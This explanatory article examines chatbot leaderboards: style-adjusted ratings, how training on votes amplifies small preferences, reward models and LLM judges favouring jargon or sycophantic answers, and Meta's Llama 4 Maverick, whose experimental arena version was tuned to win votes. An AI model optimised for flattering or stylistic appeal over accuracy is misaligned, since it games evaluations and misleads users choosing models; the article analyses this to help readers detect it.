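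A less discussed weakness is that an adjustment usually applies one coefficient to every model, although the association may vary. When Zilinskas and colleagues compared models within the same third of the ranking, more lists were associated with 13.8% higher odds of winning in the bottom group and 5.4% lower odds in the top group. The overall figure was 6.6% higher odds, or about 11 points. The adjustment therefore takes about 11 points from a top model whose lists are one standard deviation above its rivals', even though more lists seem, if anything, to have hurt top models against their closest competitors. The team gives no uncertainty intervals for these groups, so the reversal may be due to chance. Separate coefficients for different groups or subjects would address the problem but require many more votes.

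A model's fair rating lies between its raw and adjusted ratings when a feature helps its answers win and that advantage is partly bias and partly earned. For example, if half of the 27 points for varied vocabulary were bias, the fair deduction would be 13 or 14.

Adjusting for jargon could even move a rating in the wrong direction. Suppose that technical answers gain 25 points per standard deviation because they are more often correct, and lose 15 because readers dislike the jargon. A regression that omits correctness makes technical wording appear to be worth 10 points, so the adjustment subtracts 10 points from a model one standard deviation more technical than average. If the ranking is meant to reflect correctness alone, the adjustment should instead add 15 points, because the raw rating is already too low. The experiment in which people mostly rejected jargon suggests that this could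 happen in practice, so recorded votes alone don't justify adjusting a leaderboard for technical wording.

On balance, the case is strong for publishing a style-adjusted ranking alongside the raw one rather than in place of it. Publishing both takes a site almost no extra work. Readers need the raw ranking to see what voters chose, and the adjusted one to see how much the order depends on a few visible features of style.

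### How to read two rankings side by side

Suppose a company is choosing between models X and Y. The raw ranking gives X 1,510 points and Y 1,500. After adjustment for length and formatting, X has 1,485 and Y still has 1,500.

1. **Check that the rankings match.** They should have the same date, category and votes. The live compar:IA table and the one in the research paper differ in all these respects, so a model's rank in one should not be compared with its rank in the other. Find out which features the adjustment covers and which version the site displays by default.

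2. **Compare ratings before ranks.** X has lost 25 points relative to Y. In the raw ranking it has a 51% chance of beating Y, and in the adjusted one Y has a 52% chance of beating X. If there are ten models between them, the change in rank will look dramatic, but voters would find the two hard to separate in either case.

3. **Allow for the fixed point of the scale.** Scale AI sets Llama 4 Maverick to 1,000 points, so if an adjustment favours that model, all the others appear to drop. Subtracting the median change from every model's change gives a fairer picture of which ones gained or lost.

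4. **Test the change itself.** Both ratings come from the same votes, so many of their random errors are shared and largely cancel in the difference. Two overlapping intervals do not mean that nothing changed. With access to the votes, an analyst should draw bootstrap samples, calculate both ratings in each one, and take the interval of the difference. Without them, it is safer to treat models as tied if their order is unclear in either ranking.

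5. **Find the feature responsible.** Refit the ranking with one feature or group of features at a time, as Scale AI did. If X falls only when length is included, the next question is whether its longer answers contain anything the company's staff would use.

6. **Read some of the answers.** The most informative votes are those between X and models that overtook it. Someone with knowledge of the subject should mark the errors and omissions in perhaps 50 of these pairs without seeing the votes. If X's answers were usually more complete, the adjustment has probably removed earned quality. If they were padded, the adjusted rating is the better guide.

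7. **Look for features outside the adjustment.** Check whether X uses more specialised terms, steps or confident claims than Y, since neither of Arena's rankings appears to adjust for these. Its Expert leaderboard does not solve the problem. It selects the most demanding 5.5% of prompts, but it does not select voters who are experts.

8. **Choose for the purpose.** To predict which model the public will like, use the raw ranking. If people will read the answers in a system that strips the formatting, an adjustment for formatting is closer to their experience. For work where correctness matters most, neither ranking is a substitute for testing X and Y on the company's own questions, with someone checking the answers.

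## Recognising models tuned to win votes

A developer who knows which styles win votes can train a model to use them. The model then rises in the ranking without becoming more accurate or complete, and its rating alone doesn't show why it rose. Ordinary training on votes can have the same effect, even if the developer doesn't intend it.

### How training enlarges a small preference

Developers often use votes to train a reward model to score the winning answer in each pair above the losing one, then train a language model to write answers that score highly. When they add the new model to an arena, people vote on its answers, and the developers can use those votes in the next round of training.

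The second step can turn a slight preference into a habit. Suppose voters choose the more technical answer in 54% of otherwise equal pairs, and the reward model reproduces this preference exactly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, technical answers then score ln(0.54/0.46), or 0.16, higher than plain ones. A common training method maximises the score minus a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best solution is:

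new odds of technical wording = old odds × e^(0.16/β)

If the original model used technical wording in 20% of its answers, the share rises to 55% when β is 0.1 and to 86% when β is 0.05. The share rises without any change in voters' preference, because training pushes the model towards the higher-scoring style even when nearly half the voters would have chosen the other one. Going from 20% to 86% would gain the model only about 18 rating points on the leaderboard, since a 54% win rate is worth 28 points.

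New votes can correct some of a reward model's mistakes. If the reward model gives high scores to a style that people dislike, a language model trained on those scores will lose votes, and a reward model trained on the new votes should score the style lower. New votes won't correct the high score if people like a style, such as unjustified confidence, for a bad reason.

### Reward models that did not share people's dislike of jargon

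Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people chose the jargon version of an answer in 21% of pairs. They also scored the same pairs with four reward models trained on the Skywork collection. On average, the reward models scored the jargon version higher in 47.5% of pairs, and their rankings differed from the human majority's choice in more than half.

These reward models did not favour jargon overall, but they did not mark it down as people did. A program that randomly picked the jargon version in 47.5% of pairs would disagree with people on 0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209, or 49%. The reward models did no better, so their scores did not help predict which version people would choose. A language model trained on such scores could learn to use jargon in many answers where readers would prefer plain words.

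Across all five features in the experiment, the average correlation with the reward models' choices was +0.36, compared with −0.12 for people's choices. Neither average is specific to jargon. For structure, people and reward models disagreed on only about 15% of pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the reward models learned these tendencies from imbalances in their training data, which slightly favoured jargon. But most of the preferences in that data did not come from people, so the result doesn't show that training amplified a small human preference. A direct test would be to train a reward model on arena votes alone and have it score the same rewritten pairs.

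### Training on pairs in which jargon loses

To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on more examples in which the answer with jargon lost. They took training pairs in which neither answer contained jargon and had GPT-4o add some to the losing answer. They made 750 such pairs and mixed in 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the data realistic.

The jargon version scored higher in about 22% of pairs, down 25.8 percentage points (95% interval 12.5 to 39.1) and almost the same as the 21% for people. Disagreement with the human majority fell by 17 points (2.9 to 31.1). Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. A single round of training against excess length, jargon and vagueness together also worked, reducing the jargon figure to just over 23%.

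After the training, the reward models still disagreed with people on at least a third of the jargon pairs. Picking the jargon version at random in 22% of pairs would give about the same disagreement, 34%, and always picking the plain version would give only 21%. The training therefore corrected how often the reward models chose jargon, but there is little sign that the models learned when people find a technical term acceptable.

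The design of the new pairs may explain this. The answer with jargon had already lost for some other reason, and it never won in the new pairs. A reward model could learn from these pairs to penalise every technical term, including "tare" in the answer to the cook with the faulty scale. Adding pairs in which a necessary term improves the answer would reduce this risk.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-documented case of a model tuned for votes involves a chatty style rather than a technical one. On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. In its announcement, Meta reported an LMArena rating of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version". This version, listed on the site as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was not the model that people could download.

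The experimental version ranked second, or fifth after style control, according to The Decoder (2025). LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

LMArena released more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also said that Meta's reading of the rules did not match what LMArena expected of model makers, and promised to update the rules.

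Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. In remarks that Willison (2025) quoted on 1 May, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it had been "relatively easy" for the team to tune a version that could be near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning. He thus clearly admitted that Meta could tune for the arena, though his claim about the released version is also a convenient explanation for its low rank.

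Meta had disclosed that the rating was for an experimental version, but someone who read the announcement and downloaded Maverick could easily have expected to get the model that ranked second.

### What the tuned version did differently

Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions using the experimental version's answers, which LMArena had released. They gave the same prompts to the downloadable version and ran their labelling tool on each pair of answers. Strength here measures how consistently a trait distinguishes the experimental version. A strength of 0.97 means that the experimental version's answer showed more of the trait in at least 97% of pairs. A negative strength means that the downloadable version showed more of it.

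| The experimental version's answer … | Strength |
|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.97 |
| uses more bold and italics | 0.96 |
| has a more enthusiastic tone | 0.95 |
| engages more actively with the user | 0.95 |
| uses more personal pronouns | 0.94 |
| admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.03 |
| follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 |
| uses more formal language | −0.37 |
| is more concise | −0.75 |

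Voters in Chatbot Arena had only a modest preference for verbosity in 2024, with a strength of 0.16. Yet the experimental version was the more verbose one in nearly every pair. Training that magnifies a small preference would likely produce this pattern, but Meta has not published how it trained this version.

The downloadable version was more formal than the higher-ranked one, so a model doesn't need formal language to win votes. The two versions admitted uncertainty almost equally often, so fewer hedges are unlikely to explain the higher rank. The comparison did not measure the use of technical terms.

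The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap between second and 32nd place came from style, because the versions may also have differed in accuracy. Style control lowered the experimental version by only three places, but it adjusted for length and formatting, not enthusiasm. The experimental version also dropped in rank when Arena adjusted for tone and emoji along with the usual style features.

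### Choosing the best of many private versions

A developer can also tune for votes without training on them by testing several versions in private and releasing the one that scores best. Under the policy published in March 2024 (LMSYS, 2024), the developer received each tested version's rating and up to 20% of the votes.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how developers used these tests by sampling comparisons from the site between January and March 2025. They found 27 private versions that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 including Arena's separate leaderboard for vision models. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and had models on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and say that their experience of submitting models prompted the study.

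Picking the highest of several scores favours versions that were lucky in their votes. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 10 points too high on average. New votes remove this advantage, but the versions may also differ in how much people like them. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, the highest score will average about 32 points above the versions' mean, and about 28 of those points will remain no matter how many new votes are collected.

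Singh and colleagues simulated the advantage, but their paper puts the gain at about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and only about 50 points from 20 in another. According to *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical critique, the simulation only drew scores from a bell curve with an arbitrary spread. The paper's text instead describes simulated comparisons and Bradley–Terry ratings, so the researchers may have revised the simulation without updating every figure. Neither number is a reliable estimate of the actual gain on the site.

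In its reply to the paper, Arena put the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. This is a reasonable estimate of the effect of luck, but it doesn't cover real differences between versions. Arena says any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. That is a fair defence for anyone who wants votes to measure liking. It is less convincing if the versions differ mainly in tone or wording, because then the developer has found the style that wins the most votes, and new votes will keep confirming the result.

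Singh and colleagues also submitted models themselves. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that this 17-point gap was within the margin of error, which is correct. Chance alone could produce a gap of about 30 points between scores this uncertain. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. This 38-point gap is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce, so it is weak evidence that choosing between versions matters.

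Arena's other defence was that it publishes a score only for the model the developer releases. Willison objected that this doesn't address the main problem, which is that developers who can test dozens of models and leave the other scores unpublished have an incentive to pick whichever version suits the site best.

### Access to the arena's data

Developers can learn from the arena's prompts even if they never see the votes. A company that runs its own model for the site receives every prompt sent to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated from each company's share of comparisons that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had together received 29.7%.

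Arena objected that the paper put the share of open models at 8.8%, and said the real figure was 40.9%. The dispute is mostly about what counts as open. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and counts other downloadable models separately. The two groups together come to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

To see how useful the arena data could be, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of material, but varied the share that came from the arena. They tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult arena prompts. For ArenaHard, GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B.

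| Share of training data from the arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The improvement from first to last would be worth about 200 rating points if human votes had produced these win rates. The experiment used no human votes, though, and Arena rightly objected that it does not show what would happen on the real leaderboard. The gain also can't be attributed to style alone. Some of it may come from familiar questions, since 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts reappeared word for word in January 2025. The model may also have become better at answering open questions in general, which a multiple-choice test would barely detect. The experiment does show that a model can improve greatly on arena-style prompts without any gain in tested knowledge.

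### Changes to the rules

Arena has since changed its rules to prevent a repeat of the Maverick confusion. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, the leaderboard lists only models available to the public. If a developer launches a model on Arena first, it must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and must release it within two weeks of the score. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it can retest the model.

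To deal with lucky scores, Arena also introduced a "preliminary" tag in September 2025 for models it had tested anonymously before release. The tag stays until the model has received enough votes after release. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena had planned to tag models only if their developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, so the final rule is stricter.

Arena still lets developers test several versions of a model in private. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every result permanently and suggested a limit of three versions at a time. The 2026 rules include neither, so a reader can't tell whether a published score belongs to the only version tested or the best of thirty. Arena also still shares conversation data from private tests with developers.

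The rules also let a developer choose the system prompt for a public model, the hidden instructions the model receives before the user's question. These can change an answer's length and tone without changing the model, so a customer who uses the same model without those instructions may get answers in a different style from the ones people voted on.

### Why an LLM judge's taste is not evidence about people

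Many developers test their models with LLM judges because human votes are slow and expensive to collect. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between rankings from ArenaHard, which uses an LLM judge, and rankings based on human votes. However, two rankings can agree because strong models do well in both, even if the judges and the voters respond differently to style.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs, they chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The models and people disagreed most about length and vagueness.

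The evidence on scientific-sounding presentation is less direct. In MultiPref, GPT-4 Turbo favoured formal language somewhat more than people did, but formal language does not always sound scientific.

Even if LLM judges clearly preferred scientific language, that would not show that people do. Jargon is harder for people to read, but an LLM judge has no comparable difficulty with rare words and doesn't have to follow an answer's advice. A developer who relies on such a judge may therefore produce a model that does well in automated tests but annoys its users.

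### Warning signs a reader can check

The clearest warning sign is a difference between the version of a model on Arena and the released version. Words such as "experimental", "chat" or "preview" in the name of a leaderboard entry justify a closer look. Arena lets visitors choose models by name, so a reader can give the same 50 prompts to the listed model and the released one. If the Arena version gives the longer answer to 40 of them, chance is a very unlikely explanation. A system prompt could still cause the difference, so the reader can ask the developer which one Arena uses. If Arena has published some of the model's answers, the method that Findeis and colleagues used on Maverick gives a fuller comparison.

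A large drop after style control is a weaker sign of tuning for votes, because some models have always written long, heavily formatted answers. Comparing two models from the same developer is more informative. If the new model gains 30 points on the old one in the raw ranking and none in the adjusted ranking, the gain is probably tied to the features the adjustment controls for. A small drop doesn't rule out tuning either, as Maverick's fall from second to fifth shows.

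A new model that gains in the arena but not on other tests is also suspicious, provided those tests could have detected an improvement. If the old model had nearly full marks on a test, the new one can't score much higher, and a mathematics test won't show whether a model has become better at explaining tax rules. A better test is to have a specialist compare both models' answers to the reader's own questions without knowing which model wrote which. If voters clearly favour the new model but the specialist finds no improvement, style becomes a more likely explanation. Clearer explanations could produce the same result, so the specialist should also note which answers would be easier to use.

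A model's score is worth checking again after its "preliminary" tag is removed. A fall suggests that the early score was partly luck, or that the new voters have different tastes or ask different questions. A stable score doesn't rule out either kind of tuning, because people may keep rewarding the same style.

A reader can check whether a developer has tuned a model towards technical wording by comparing successive versions on the same prompts and counting the specialised terms that a plain word could replace. The count may well go down, because a developer who follows the votes might find that plain, friendly answers win more of them. Maverick's arena version, for example, was less formal than the released one.
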